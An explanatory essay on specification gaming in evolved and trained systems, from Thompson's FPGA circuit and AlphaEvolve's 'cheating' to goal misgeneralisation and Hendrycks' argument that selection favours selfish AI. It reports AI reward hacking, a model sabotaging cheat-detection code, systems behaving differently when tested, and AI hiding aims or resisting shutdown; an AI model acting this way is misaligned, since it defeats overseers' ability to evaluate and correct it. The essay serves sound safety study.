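Researchers swapped stories about such exploits for decades but seldom published them. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* collects 32 anecdotes from the people involved, including these:

| Intended result | Measure | What evolved |
|---|---|---|
| A simulated creature that walks (Karl Sims) | Average speed over the ground during ten seconds | Tall, rigid creatures that fell over |
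| A simulated creature that jumps (Peter Krcah) | Greatest height of its centre of gravity | Some tall towers that stood still |
| A repaired sorting program (GenProg, which evolves fixes for faulty software) | Whether the output was in order | A program that always returned an empty list |
| Software that brakes aircraft landing on a carrier (Robert Feldt) | Low mechanical stress in a simulator | Forces so large that the simulator's number overflowed and it recorded zero |
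| Networks that learn which objects are safe to eat (Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune) | Correct choices when offered food and poison | Networks that ignored the objects and alternated between eating and not eating, because food and poison always alternated |

Each measure works well for the designs its author had in mind. For example, among creatures that walk, the fastest are good walkers. But the search also tests designs the author never considered, and the measure fails for those.

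Most of the fixes were simple. Sims let each creature settle before measuring its speed, and the team studying food and poison randomised the order in which they appeared. The anecdotes come from 90 that researchers volunteered, so they show that exploits occur in many kinds of system but can't be used to estimate how often.

In one GenProg experiment, the evaluator compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files, and one candidate deleted the files. With no answers to compare against, the evaluator gave perfect scores to that candidate and every other candidate. The deletion gave the candidate no advantage over the others, but selection stopped working because they all had the same score.

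### A circuit that depended on its chip

A design can do its task properly and still depend on things nobody intended it to use. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) gives the best-known example. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a real field-programmable gate array, a chip whose cells software can rewire. He used a 10 by 10 corner of the chip, where each cell could perform a simple logical operation and exchange signals with its neighbours. A string of 1,800 bits specified the whole arrangement.

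The circuit had to tell apart two tones, of 1,000 and 10,000 cycles per second, by producing a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A clock would have made this easy, but the circuit had none. A cell responds within a few billionths of a second, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a thousandth of a second. Many people thought the task was impossible.

Thompson used a genetic algorithm with a population of 50. A computer loaded each candidate circuit onto the chip, played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. At first, small measurement effects gave some credit to useless circuits that passed the input straight through to the output, and the search got stuck on them until Thompson adjusted the scoring formula to give them zero.

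In the first generation, the best circuit produced 5 volts regardless of its input. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. The experiment ran for 5,000 generations over two to three weeks.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held their outputs constant and checked whether the circuit still worked. It needed only 32 cells. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet holding one of them constant severely damaged performance. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

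Later probing indicated that they fine-tuned the delays of signals passing nearby. Engineers never fully explained the main timing mechanism. The circuit's gates were inactive during each pulse of the tone, but within 200 billionths of a second of the pulse's end, the output reflected how long the pulse had lasted.

The circuit worked less well away from the conditions in which it had evolved. When Thompson moved it to another corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The original circuit also did worse on a different chip of the same model. It worked perfectly over the range of about 10°C to which the population was exposed during evolution. When Thompson took the chip beyond that range, by heating it with a light bulb or cooling it by opening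 the laboratory windows, the output began to flicker for one of the tones.

Thompson's evolved circuit lost only some of its performance on other chips, although popular accounts often say it failed completely. Even a partial loss matters, because engineers expect a digital design to work on any chip of the same model. They achieve this by limiting how the parts may interact, so that the design depends only on properties the manufacturer guarantees. Thompson's algorithm had no such limits, so anything that stayed constant during the tests, such as stray coupling between two particular cells, could become part of the design.

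Feldt's aircraft brakes exploited an error in a simulator, so they would have failed in reality. Thompson's circuit used real physics that a simulator would probably have left out. In both cases the design relied on a difference between the designer's model and the system it was tested in. Thompson proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips from separate batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that a circuit could score well only by using properties the chips shared. He warned that this might not succeed, because no set of tests can include every combination of conditions.

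### Loose checks in mathematics

Evolved systems can exploit the measure even in mathematics, where a construction either satisfies the conditions or doesn't, because a computer often checks only an approximation of those conditions. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems and observed what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited faults in the set-up.

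The first problem researchers gave AlphaEvolve was to propose a function that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself. The evaluator estimated the overlap by numerical integration, which samples a curve at a limited number of points to estimate the area under it. AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing very irregular functions that received impossibly high scores. As a simple illustration, a curve that equals 1 at every sampled point and 0 everywhere else has an estimated area of 1 for each unit of width, but a true area of zero.

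The mathematicians say they would now allow only step functions, which are flat apart from jumps, with a fixed step width and a limit on their height. A program can calculate the area under such a function exactly, so there is nothing to exploit between the sampled points. They used this approach on similar problems and beat the previous records.

Conditions that must hold everywhere cause the same trouble. Suppose a function must never be negative and the evaluator checks only whole numbers. The function *x*² − *x* passes, because it is 0 at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 and positive at every other whole number, but it is −0.25 at *x* = 0.5. In one problem about polynomials, Georgiev and colleagues used a coarse set of points for speed during the search, then checked the results on a finer set.

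Rounding is another weakness, because computers usually store numbers to a limited precision and a value slightly below zero can come out as zero. For some problems, the team compared a fast evaluator that rounds, which they call "leaky", with a slower one that used exact fractions. For the touching-spheres problem, they accepted a tiny numerical error because a mathematical argument showed that an arrangement so close to correct could be made exact.

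The strictest check was a formal proof. For one family of constructions in three dimensions, an AI system called Deep Think wrote a proof, and another, AlphaProof, translated it into the proof-checking language Lean. In four and five dimensions, the proofs were too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked them by hand.

Other AlphaEvolve users found exploits in the code itself. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports one user's account of a program that defined its own type of list and changed what the list's length meant. Before each experiment, an AI critic looked for types of loopholes the developers already knew. It caught many common ones, but new exploits still often appeared during the search.

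### Is evolution worse than reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning also favours whatever raises the score, and produces similar exploits. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes training language models to enter machine-learning competitions. On difficult tasks, some models randomly shuffled the sample submission provided and handed it in. This earned a small reward, and progress soon stalled.

Few experiments directly compare evolution strategies with reinforcement learning. Qiu and colleagues saw reward hacking with reinforcement learning but not with their evolution strategy, though they tested only one model and one simple reward. An anecdote from the University of Freiburg points the other way. A team there used an evolution strategy to play the Atari game Q*bert, and it found an unknown bug that made the platforms blink and the points pile up, raising the record from about 24,000 to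 nearly a million. Reinforcement learning systems had often played Atari games, but this was not a controlled test of which method finds more bugs.

The available evidence therefore doesn't show that evolution is generally worse. The quality of the evaluator and the candidates' freedom to interfere with it probably matter more than the search method. Someone who collects 1,000 unrelated attempts and keeps the top scorer may also pick an exploit. In the study of transaction scheduling, another of the five tasks had a scorer so loose that, without an extra check, all three methods tested would have ranked an exploit first.

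When a language model with fixed weights writes the programs, deleting a program that exploits the measure, along with its descendants, removes the exploit. But when reinforcement learning or evolution strategies train a model, the tendency to exploit the measure can remain in its weights, where it may affect other tasks.

### Which remedies work?

The most direct remedy is to keep candidates away from the evaluator. In *Progress over Points* (2025), a language model wrote candidates for training a small language model faster, and it could edit any part of the training code. When a candidate ran, the evaluator replaced its data selection and its formula for measuring error with protected versions, so changing them gained nothing. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) recommends restricting the edits as well. It reports that exploits were more frequent and subtler when the model could rewrite whole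 files than when it could change only selected passages.

A candidate can exploit a measure without tampering with it. In one experiment in *Let the Barbarians In*, programs had to spread work evenly among a large model's parts, called experts. One program achieved an excellent balance by giving 97% of the experts no weight.

Hidden tests are good at catching programs that have memorised the answers or, as in some programming contests, fitted the public tests too closely. They are less useful when they share the visible tests' flaw. If a hidden test had run GenProg's sorting program on new numbers but only checked the order of the output, an empty list would still have passed. Hidden tests also lose their value if their scores influence which candidates reproduce, because selection then acts on them too.

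Using several evaluators helps if they have different weaknesses. If three independent checks each miss 10% of exploits, all three miss 0.1%, but if they share a blind spot, the second and third catch nothing there that the first missed. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, one task was to plan cheap data transfers across a network. The simulator took its prices from the network data that each program submitted instead of from the real network, so a program could make its plan appear to cost a fraction of the true amount. Running the plan again gave the same false cost, and only comparing the submitted network with the real one revealed the exploit.

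Language models can also act as judges. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a second agent reads the code of every candidate that passes the tests. If it flags a candidate as an exploit, that candidate cannot become a parent. This is better than checking only the final winner, because the search doesn't use its remaining budget to refine an exploit. In *Frontis-MA1*, the judge instead checks code before the test, and any code it flags gets a reward of −0.5. But judges can miss exploits and flag legitimate code. *EvilGenie* (2025) compares hidden tests, model judges and checks for edited test files, and found that the best choice depends on the purpose. A method that limits the harm from exploits may not be the best one for finding every case.

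Formal verification is the strongest check on a property that someone can state exactly. It covers all inputs, not just those in a test. But it proves only the stated property. If a sorting program is required only to put its output in order, a program that always returns an empty list passes. The person writing the requirement has to think to add that the output must contain the same items as the input.

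People can sometimes spot flaws in a solution that no one thought to rule out in advance. In one anecdote, a search for underground rock layers that would explain the echoes from controlled explosions produced layouts that scored very highly, but a geologist could see at once that they were absurd. In another, a search for optical systems produced a design that beat earlier ones by a factor of two but included a lens more than 20 metres thick. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* advises researchers to look regularly at what their simulations produce. This works well for creatures and lenses, but less well for a long program in which the only sign of a problem is a missing check.

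Even when people find an exploit, the search may already have discarded a better solution. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes evolving rules for what a language model should keep in its working memory. The evaluator didn't check that programs had kept only the permitted amount, and the search produced two different exploits. In one run, the researchers rejected the top-scoring program, from iteration 1,264, and instead reported one from iteration 1,073 that the search had discarded.

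### What repeated repair leaves behind

Fixing an evaluator changes which exploits can succeed. In a second attempt to evolve jumping creatures, Krcah measured how high the block that started nearest the ground rose, so a tower that stood still would score nothing. Some of the new creatures were very tall and scored almost ten times better than before. Krcah watched them and saw that they had a heavy head on a long pole. They toppled head first, which swung the foot of the pole into the air.

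Charles Ofria had to make several repairs while studying digital organisms, which are programs that copy themselves. Some could copy themselves faster by performing certain computing tasks. Ofria wanted to study how populations cope with frequent mutations without the organisms also becoming faster, so the system paused at every mutation, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

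Copying rates stayed level for a while, then rose. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received the inputs that the test environment always supplied. They passed the test because they seemed not to copy at all, then copied quickly in the normal environment. This required no awareness of being tested, because the test removed mutants that copied quickly under test conditions and left those that did so only elsewhere.

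Ofria then gave the test random inputs like those in the normal environment. Copying rates still rose, because organisms evolved that performed the useful tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of skipping them during the test and passing. Only about one in 1,000 such organisms would have passed ten independent tests, but an organism that performed the tasks 5% of the time would still have passed all ten about 60% of the time. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each lineage and eliminating any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

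People who repair evaluators can create the same kind of selection, because they fix the exploits they notice. For example, a search might be able to reach ten exploits, eight obvious and two subtle. If each round of inspection and repair removes 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones, an average of 0.08 obvious and 1.62 subtle exploits remain after two rounds. The repairs are worthwhile, since they reduce the total from ten to fewer than two. But the share of exploits that are subtle rises from 20% to 95%, so another inspection of the same kind would miss most of those left.

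## Does human evolution show that selected minds depart from what selected them?

Evolved programs often exploit a measure that leaves something out. But even a perfect measure might not be enough, because a system can score well on it while pursuing something else. The best-known evidence for this worry is the human species, and the argument has four steps:

1. Evolution selected human ancestors for reproductive success. More exactly, it selected for inclusive genetic fitness, which also counts the genes that relatives pass on thanks to a person's help.
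2. It produced people who pursue other things, such as food, sex and status. These pursuits used to lead to surviving children, but contraception now lets people have sex without having any.
3. Training an AI system also selects by results.
4. So a trained AI system may pursue goals that its trainers did not choose.

Few people dispute that selected minds may depart from what selected them. They disagree about how likely this is, how much harm it would do, and whether human history is any guide.

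### Two objectives

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave the argument its standard form. The paper defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possibilities for ones that score highly on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches for weights that score well on an objective. The paper calls gradient descent the base optimiser and that objective the base objective.

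The trained network might also search, for example by comparing plans before it acts. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser. They call the measure it uses to judge options its mesa-objective. Programmers write the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever objective training happened to find that produced good results. In the analogy, natural selection is the base optimiser and human brains are mesa-optimisers. Plants mostly follow fixed rules, so they have no mesa-objective.

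Suppose an agent trains in mazes where every door is red, and it earns 1 point for reaching a door. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things both score 1 in every maze, so we can't tell them apart by score. In a new maze with a blue door and a red vase, the door-seeker goes to the door. The red-seeker still navigates well, but it goes to the vase instead of the door.

The inner alignment problem is making the mesa-objective match the base objective, and the outer alignment problem is making the base objective match what the programmers want. The program that returned an empty list because its evaluator checked only the order of the output was an outer failure. The red-seeker was an inner failure, because a point for reaching a door was the right reward.

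Hubinger and colleagues call the comparison with evolution an "evocative analogy" and don't expect it to survive intense scrutiny. They also don't claim that every trained network is an optimiser, and in 2019 they had few examples of networks that had learned to search. Many language models now write out and compare plans before acting, which is a form of search, but it is less clear that any stable objective guides it.

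### Why alignment might fail suddenly

In 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute added a claim about timing, known as the "sharp left turn". He expects an AI system to become skilled in many fields at once, and its good behaviour to break down at the same time. His colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky expressed the idea as "Capabilities generalize further than alignment".

*"Sharp Left Turn" Discourse* (Byrnes, 2025) reviews the reasoning. Mistaken beliefs lead to failures that help people correct them. If an engineer has the wrong theory of bridges, the bridges fall down, and the habits of thought that fix the theory also work in other fields. People reached the Moon even though evolution never selected for rocket engineers. But if an AI system values the wrong thing, nothing in the world corrects it as long as it behaves well wherever its trainers look.

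Others argue the reverse, that alignment should extend further than capability, because knowing what people want is usually easier than knowing how to achieve it. Someone who doesn't know how to make a deadly virus can still oppose making one, and an AI system that had learned this preference could keep it as its skills grew. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether training gives a system the preference itself or only something that matched it in the cases the trainers tried.

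### Did evolution train human values?

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the comparison between human evolution and AI training matches the wrong processes. Evolution shaped the brain's learning rules and reward circuits, and each person then learned values from a lifetime of experience. People today and people in the Stone Age are therefore like separate training runs. If a developer trains one copy of a network on chess and a fresh copy on cooking, the difference in their behavior doesn't show how the chess network would handle cooking tasks.

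Pope also explains why human abilities rose so fast. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection changes the genes once. For most of the past, nearly all of that learning disappeared when the learner died, but culture let people pass some of it on. If one part in 10,000 survives, culture accumulates knowledge roughly 100,000 times as fast as genes do.

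AI developers have no comparable reserve to release. To recreate it, they would have to train a network for billions of steps without supervision, delete it, make one small change to the set-up and start again. Researchers have tried milder versions of this two-level training. One well-known method used 10 to 40 times more computing on the inner level than on the outer one, but later work performed about as well with almost no inner-level computing. Pope accepts that AI could still improve quickly, for instance by doing AI research, but thinks developers could study the risks by experiment.

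This is a good objection to predicting a sudden jump from human history, but it is less successful against the claim that goals depart from the measure. When the contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960, many women who had grown up without it began to take it. They didn't need a new upbringing to separate what they wanted from reproduction. Pope could reply that these women kept the values they had learned, and that the gap lay between reproduction and the brain's reward circuits. But the comparison Pope prefers also has a gap, because goals can differ from reward within a single lifetime. As Byrnes points out, a person can know that cocaine would be rewarding and not want any, although the gap is welcome in that case.

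Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, and uses a story instead. A designer called Ev gives humans their drives, such as a taste for sugar and an aversion to pain, and tests them in Africa 100,000 years ago, where they lead people to reproduce successfully. Ev returns today and finds ice cream, video games, birth control and drugs that suppress hunger. The drives still work as designed, but people have used their knowledge to create options that Ev never tested.

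The story could still apply if gradient descent didn't resemble natural selection, but only if the designer stayed away for 100,000 years, which Pope says no sane developer would do. Byrnes calls it an important difference that people can supervise an AI system while it runs, but doubts that they could keep up with systems that continually produce new ideas and options.

Pope expects existing safety methods to keep up with advances in capability. Pope lists eight methods and eleven advances, and thinks none of the 88 pairings should conflict catastrophically. That is plausible, but most of the advances were technical improvements, such as training on a better-chosen amount of data or using less memory. They are therefore weak evidence about systems that can change their own circumstances as people did.

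### Eight billion copies

*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, a 2023 essay by the AI researcher Jacob Cannell, accepts the analogy but draws the opposite lesson. It argues that humans are an enormous success as measured by what evolution selects for, the number of copies of their genes. There are about 8 billion people and only a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. Cannell adds that if intelligence usually led a species to stop reproducing, archaeologists might have found the ruins of earlier intelligent species that died out this way. The absence of such ruins is weak evidence, because humans may be the first species to become this intelligent.

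A commenter called TekhneMakre objected that natural selection within a species favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whether or not the population grows. Suppose carriers of a gene always have 10% more offspring than non-carriers, but the gene's spread lowers everyone's number of offspring by up to 20%. The gene still takes over. Once it has, each individual in a previously stable population leaves 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 descendants, so the population shrinks by 12% every generation.

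Cannell replied that selection also acts between groups and species, which tends to remove genes like this one. TekhneMakre answered that human brains were shaped mainly by selection within the species. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a dialogue between the two, TekhneMakre proposes looking at what people do with their opportunities. A man who wanted as many genetic descendants as possible would donate sperm whenever he could, and very few men do. Cannell points to the few who go to great lengths to donate, and argues that a population can do well even when most of its members don't.

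TekhneMakre conceded that "misaligned with evolution" is the wrong phrase, because evolution has no plans that people could frustrate. The replacement was "selection-misaligned", meaning that a process selected for one thing and produced an agent that pursues another.

Cannell and TekhneMakre can both be right, since Cannell measures the result so far and TekhneMakre asks what people are aiming at. For AI safety, the aim matters more. Most countries now have birth rates below the roughly 2.1 children per woman that keep a population steady. Cannell expects natural selection to correct such trends, because people who strongly want children leave more descendants. But that correction takes many generations, and it works by replacing people rather than changing what they want. Developers could not rely on such a slow correction if a powerful AI system had the wrong goals.

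Cannell's optimism also depends on there being many minds, whose differences partly cancel out. If one medieval person took over the world by magic, Cannell estimates a 50% to 90% chance that humans would still do reasonably well by evolution's measure. Cannell accepts that the remaining 10% to 50% chance of failure would be a high risk if one AI system took over in the same way.

### Which AI methods resemble natural selection?

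The analogy is stronger for some ways of making AI than for others:

| | Natural selection | Evolutionary algorithm | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Genes, which build brains that then learn | Whatever the designer chose to vary, from weights to whole agents | The weights of one network |
| Information in each step | Who left more descendants | A score for each candidate | A slope for every weight |
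| Can the selector inspect the candidate? | No | The algorithm usually sees only scores, but people can study the candidate | The calculation uses every weight, and people can study the network |
| Can it correct the candidate midway? | Not during a lifetime | People can stop the run or change the score, but seldom alter a candidate during its test | People can change the data or reward at any step |

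Keeping the better of two candidates supplies at most one bit of information, and keeping the best of 1,000 supplies about ten. Gradient descent calculates a slope for every weight, so it can shape behaviour far more precisely. But in the red-door example, if the red-seeker already gets a perfect score in every training maze, no slope points towards seeking doors instead. The trainers have to add a blue door, or examine the network to find out what it responds to.

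Unlike natural selection, a breeder can choose the conditions of selection. The essay *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* therefore compares AI training to dog breeding. Breeders chose both the environment and the traits they rewarded, and most breeds rarely attack people unprompted. The essay also notes that language models can represent ideas such as "what my developers want", which no genome does, so training can connect behaviour to those ideas. It includes two caveats. Understanding a goal is different from adopting it, and friendly dogs might stop being safe if they became superintelligent, because they might decide to replace humanity with better owners.

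Buckman argues the opposite in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*. A network normally trains first and then runs with fixed weights, while people keep learning as they act. Training a broadly capable model also takes an internet's worth of text, far more than anyone reads in a lifetime. These are real resemblances to evolution, but they concern when training stops and how much data it needs, not how closely trainers can control the result.

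The closest parallels to human evolution are systems with two levels, where selection shapes a learner that then develops without correction. AutoML-Zero, which evolved learning rules, had two levels, but people decided what its programs should learn to predict. The parallel is closer when the search also determines what the learner finds rewarding.

Around 2010, Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and a colleague built a small simulation of an agent that could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. The agent's fitness depended only on how much of its life it spent not hungry. They searched for the reward function that led a learning agent to the highest fitness. The best one also rewarded the agent for not being thirsty, although drinking didn't count toward fitness. This drive was useful because it led the agent to learn to drink before looking for food. If thirst no longer prevented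 eating, the same drive would distract the agent.

Self-evolving agents have some of this structure too. The hyperagents that wrote reward functions for a simulated robot competed on how well the trained robot performed, and agents that build up memories keep changing between tests. But developers can record every edit and memory, and the inner level does far less than a billion times as much learning as the outer one. Fine-tuning a language model with an evolution strategy is further from natural selection and closer to gradient descent, because it estimates a slope and moves a single set of weights along it.

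### Agents that run past the coin

Researchers can now test the conclusion without relying on human history. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes two ways a trained system can fail in new conditions. It can act incompetently, which is called capability misgeneralisation, or it can competently pursue a goal its designers did not intend, which is called goal misgeneralisation. Making the system better at predicting the results of its actions should help with incompetence, but it can also make the system more effective at pursuing an unintended goal.

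*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduced the term and reported the first experiments dedicated to the problem. In one, an agent learned a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end. In another, agents earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce during training, and when they were plentiful, the agents collected far more than they could use. This resembles the human taste for sugar, in that something useful became a goal in itself.

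The agents were small, and their behaviour doesn't prove that they had a mesa-objective. A simple habit of moving right would produce the same result as a search for ways to reach the right-hand wall. The mistake was also easy to reduce by training agents on more varied levels.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why ordinary training can miss the problem. If the coin lies at the end in 990 of 1,000 levels, an agent that always runs to the end scores 99% on average, so a training method that accepts any agent within 1% of the best average score could settle on it. Regret is the gap between the best possible score in a level and the agent's score. The runner's regret is 0 in most levels but 1, the maximum, in the ten where the coin is elsewhere. A method that minimises the worst regret would therefore reject the runner.

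The researchers proved that this objective rules out goal misgeneralisation in their formal setting, while maximising the average does not. In simple grid worlds, agents trained on random levels learned the wrong goal. Methods that searched for high-regret levels were more robust, though they didn't always find the ideal agent. These methods can help only if they can generate a level where the two goals differ and score it correctly, which is easy with coins but hard with a goal such as honesty.

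In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, sometimes saying that AI should enslave humans. This didn't happen when the requests in the training data explained that the insecure code was for a security class. The code was equally flawed in both cases, so the difference depended on what writing such code implied about the writer.

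Later that year, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar effect from reward hacking. They gave a model information about how to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on tasks that rewarded cheating. As it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave elsewhere, and in 12% of trials it sabotaged code meant to detect cheating. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

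The optimist in *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional debate about evolution and AI, objects that developers routinely train networks for very specific tasks and get what they trained for. The experiments partly support this, since agents usually did the intended thing in conditions like those of training. But they also show that skilled systems can behave in unintended ways in other conditions, and this evidence doesn't depend on a comparison with evolution.

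The analogy adds less to this evidence than its prominence suggests. It is a single case, so developers can't use it to estimate how often training will go wrong. It also didn't predict that a few thousand examples of bad code would change a model's answers about humanity, or that one sentence of instructions, which has no equivalent in natural selection, could prevent much of the damage.

Human history provides an example of selected minds greatly enlarging their own options, on a scale that no experiment has reached. Moving a coin to a new place in an experiment is a small change by comparison. Researchers could widen an agent's options gradually and check its behaviour at each stage, but the last stage is hard to test safely. They would have to give the agent real power over its surroundings, or put it in a simulation that it could not distinguish from reality.

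## Would selection among AI systems favour selfish ones?

After developers train an AI system, people decide whether to keep, copy or replace it, so selection can act among finished systems as well as during training. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that this selection will probably make the most influential AI systems selfish.

A "selfish" system here means one that behaves in ways that spread its own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal may eat the ant and become the fluke's next host. The fluke has no plan, but flukes that do this leave more descendants. For an AI system, the information could be its code, its weights or its general design.

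The argument has five steps:

1. Companies and countries compete, so they adopt whichever AI works best and let it make more and more decisions. Those that hold back lose ground.
2. There will be many different AI systems, because people want them for different jobs.
3. New systems will resemble successful earlier ones, because developers copy, adapt and imitate what works. Even when they train a model from scratch, they usually reuse proven designs and data.
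4. Some systems will spread more than others, partly because of traits that help them persist, such as being hard to switch off.
5. Those traits will become more common, even if some developers build systems without them.

Steps 2 to 4 are Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. To illustrate step 4, Hendrycks imagines two AI systems, one easy to deactivate and the other tightly integrated into daily operations. People are more likely to deactivate the first, so the second survives. Similarly, an agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break the law. The less restricted agent will sometimes earn more for its owner, and competitors may copy it.

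Something similar has happened on a small scale. When OpenAI replaced its model GPT-4o in August 2025, users who had grown attached to it complained, and the company brought it back within days. The model's appeal helped it persist, whether or not it wanted to. But OpenAI remained in control and removed it from ChatGPT the following February.

The first three steps are hard to dispute, but the fourth is less certain. Accuracy and low cost also help a system spread, and a dangerous trait may drive customers away. Hendrycks expects competition to reward performance more than safety. One example is the move from programs with readable rules, such as IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, to deep networks that nobody fully understands.

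Hendrycks also defines selfishness very broadly, so that it includes a system that automates a task and leaves people jobless, even if the system has no concept of a person. So selfish AI in this sense could spread without any system seeking power. The more alarming version of the conclusion depends on how AI would treat people it didn't need. Selfish people often cooperate because they rely on one another, and Hendrycks thinks highly capable AI systems would have no such reason to cooperate with us.

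### Counting the copies

Hendrycks points out that nothing in this reasoning depends on biology, and cites the Price equation, which the population geneticist George Price published in 1970. It divides the change in a trait's average into two parts:

change in *z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w* × Δ*z*)/*w̄*

Here *z* is 1 for a system with the trait and 0 for a system without it, so the average, *z̄*, is the share of systems that have it. *w* is the number of copies a system leaves, and *w̄* is its average. Cov is covariance, which is positive if systems with the trait tend to leave more copies. Δ*z* is the average difference in *z* between a system and its copies, and E is an average over all systems.

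Suppose half of all systems have a trait that makes them hard to switch off (*z* = 1) and the rest don't (*z* = 0). Systems with the trait leave 3 copies each (*w* = 3) and the others leave 2 (*w* = 2), so the average is 2.5. The covariance of *w* and *z* is the average of *w* × *z* minus the product of their averages, or 1.5 − 2.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Dividing this by the average *w* of 2.5 gives 0.1, so the trait's share rises from 50% to 60%. Counting the copies gives the same answer, since 3 of every 5 have the trait.

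The second term is zero in this example because every copy is exact, but it matters when developers redesign the copies. If they remove the trait from one in three of the copies that would have inherited it, Δ*z* is −1/3 for systems with the trait and 0 for the others. The second term is then 0.5 × 3 × (−1/3)/2.5 = −0.2. This outweighs the 0.1 from selection, and the trait's share falls to 40%.

When the calculation is repeated over many generations, the trait's share settles at 70% if developers remove it from only one in ten of these copies each time. To make it die out, they have to remove it from at least a third. Redesign can also spread a trait, for instance if developers add it because customers like it, or if a self-evolving agent writes it into its next version.

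The equation holds for anything that leaves copies, so it can't show whether selfish AI will spread. That depends on how many copies each kind of system leaves and how often people notice and change selfishness in these systems.

### Dogs and foxes

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions. But dog breeding meets them too, and has produced many meek and obedient breeds. Aggressive dogs often leave no offspring because people kill them or prevent them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks defines natural selection in a way that includes breeding, then draws conclusions that apply only to blind selection, where nobody is choosing.

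They think AI is currently domesticated, meaning that people control its reproduction. People decided to build GPT-5; it didn't arise from GPT-4 competing in the wild. People also try to weed out systems that deceive or disobey. Developers borrow ideas from rival products and sometimes redesign a whole system at once, while biological evolution mostly proceeds by small changes within separate lineages.

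Hendrycks had anticipated part of this objection, arguing that if competition forces a company to choose the most profitable system, it may matter little that a person makes the choice. Boudry and Friederich reply that flying and nuclear power became safer despite competition, thanks to customers, regulators and liability laws. They admit that AI may be harder to regulate because it has far more uses and its workings are harder to understand.

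The best-known experiment on breeding for docility began in Siberia in 1959. The geneticist Dmitry Belyaev, and later Lyudmila Trut, tested how silver foxes reacted to people and bred only the tamest, usually no more than a fifth of each generation. They limited the foxes' contact with people so that any tameness would come from breeding, not training. Trut reported in 1999 that the tamest class, which sought human contact and licked the researchers like dogs, made up 18% of pups in the tenth generation and 70–80% after 30 to 35 generations. The team also bred a separate group for aggression, and those foxes became more aggressive.

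So selection can favour docility and produce it quickly. But the researchers had advantages that AI developers may not have. Their first foxes came from fur farms, where people had already bred them for decades. The researchers controlled every mating and could directly observe the trait they wanted. They weren't trying to breed cleverer foxes, and a fox was unlikely to work out the purpose of the test and behave differently afterwards.

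Boudry and Friederich stress that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe". Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. They also consider an AI system that understands how people select systems and hides its real aims. They reply that such a system must already be selfish, so hiding can't explain how it became selfish. This is a good answer if selection alone is supposed to make systems selfish. But training could produce an unwanted aim in another way, such as goal misgeneralisation, and selection could then favour the systems that hid it best.

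### Milk and intelligence

In April 2026 Müller and colleagues published a paper on "evolvable AI", meaning AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. They think catastrophe is less likely if people choose which systems reproduce, as breeders do, than if systems spread by their own success, as in an ecosystem. But they doubt that people can keep control of that choice.

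The main concern in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, is that selecting for intelligence, as AI developers do, will make AI better at deceiving people and more likely to escape their control. By contrast, breeding cows for milk leaves the farmer in control, because giving more milk doesn't make a cow better at opening gates.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that chess computers now play far better than any grandmaster but are no harder to control. This shows that a system can become more capable without wanting to escape. But a chess program can only choose chess moves, while an agent that writes code and persuades people has skills that would also help it evade control. So even if selecting for intelligence doesn't give a system bad goals, it makes any bad goals the system has more dangerous.

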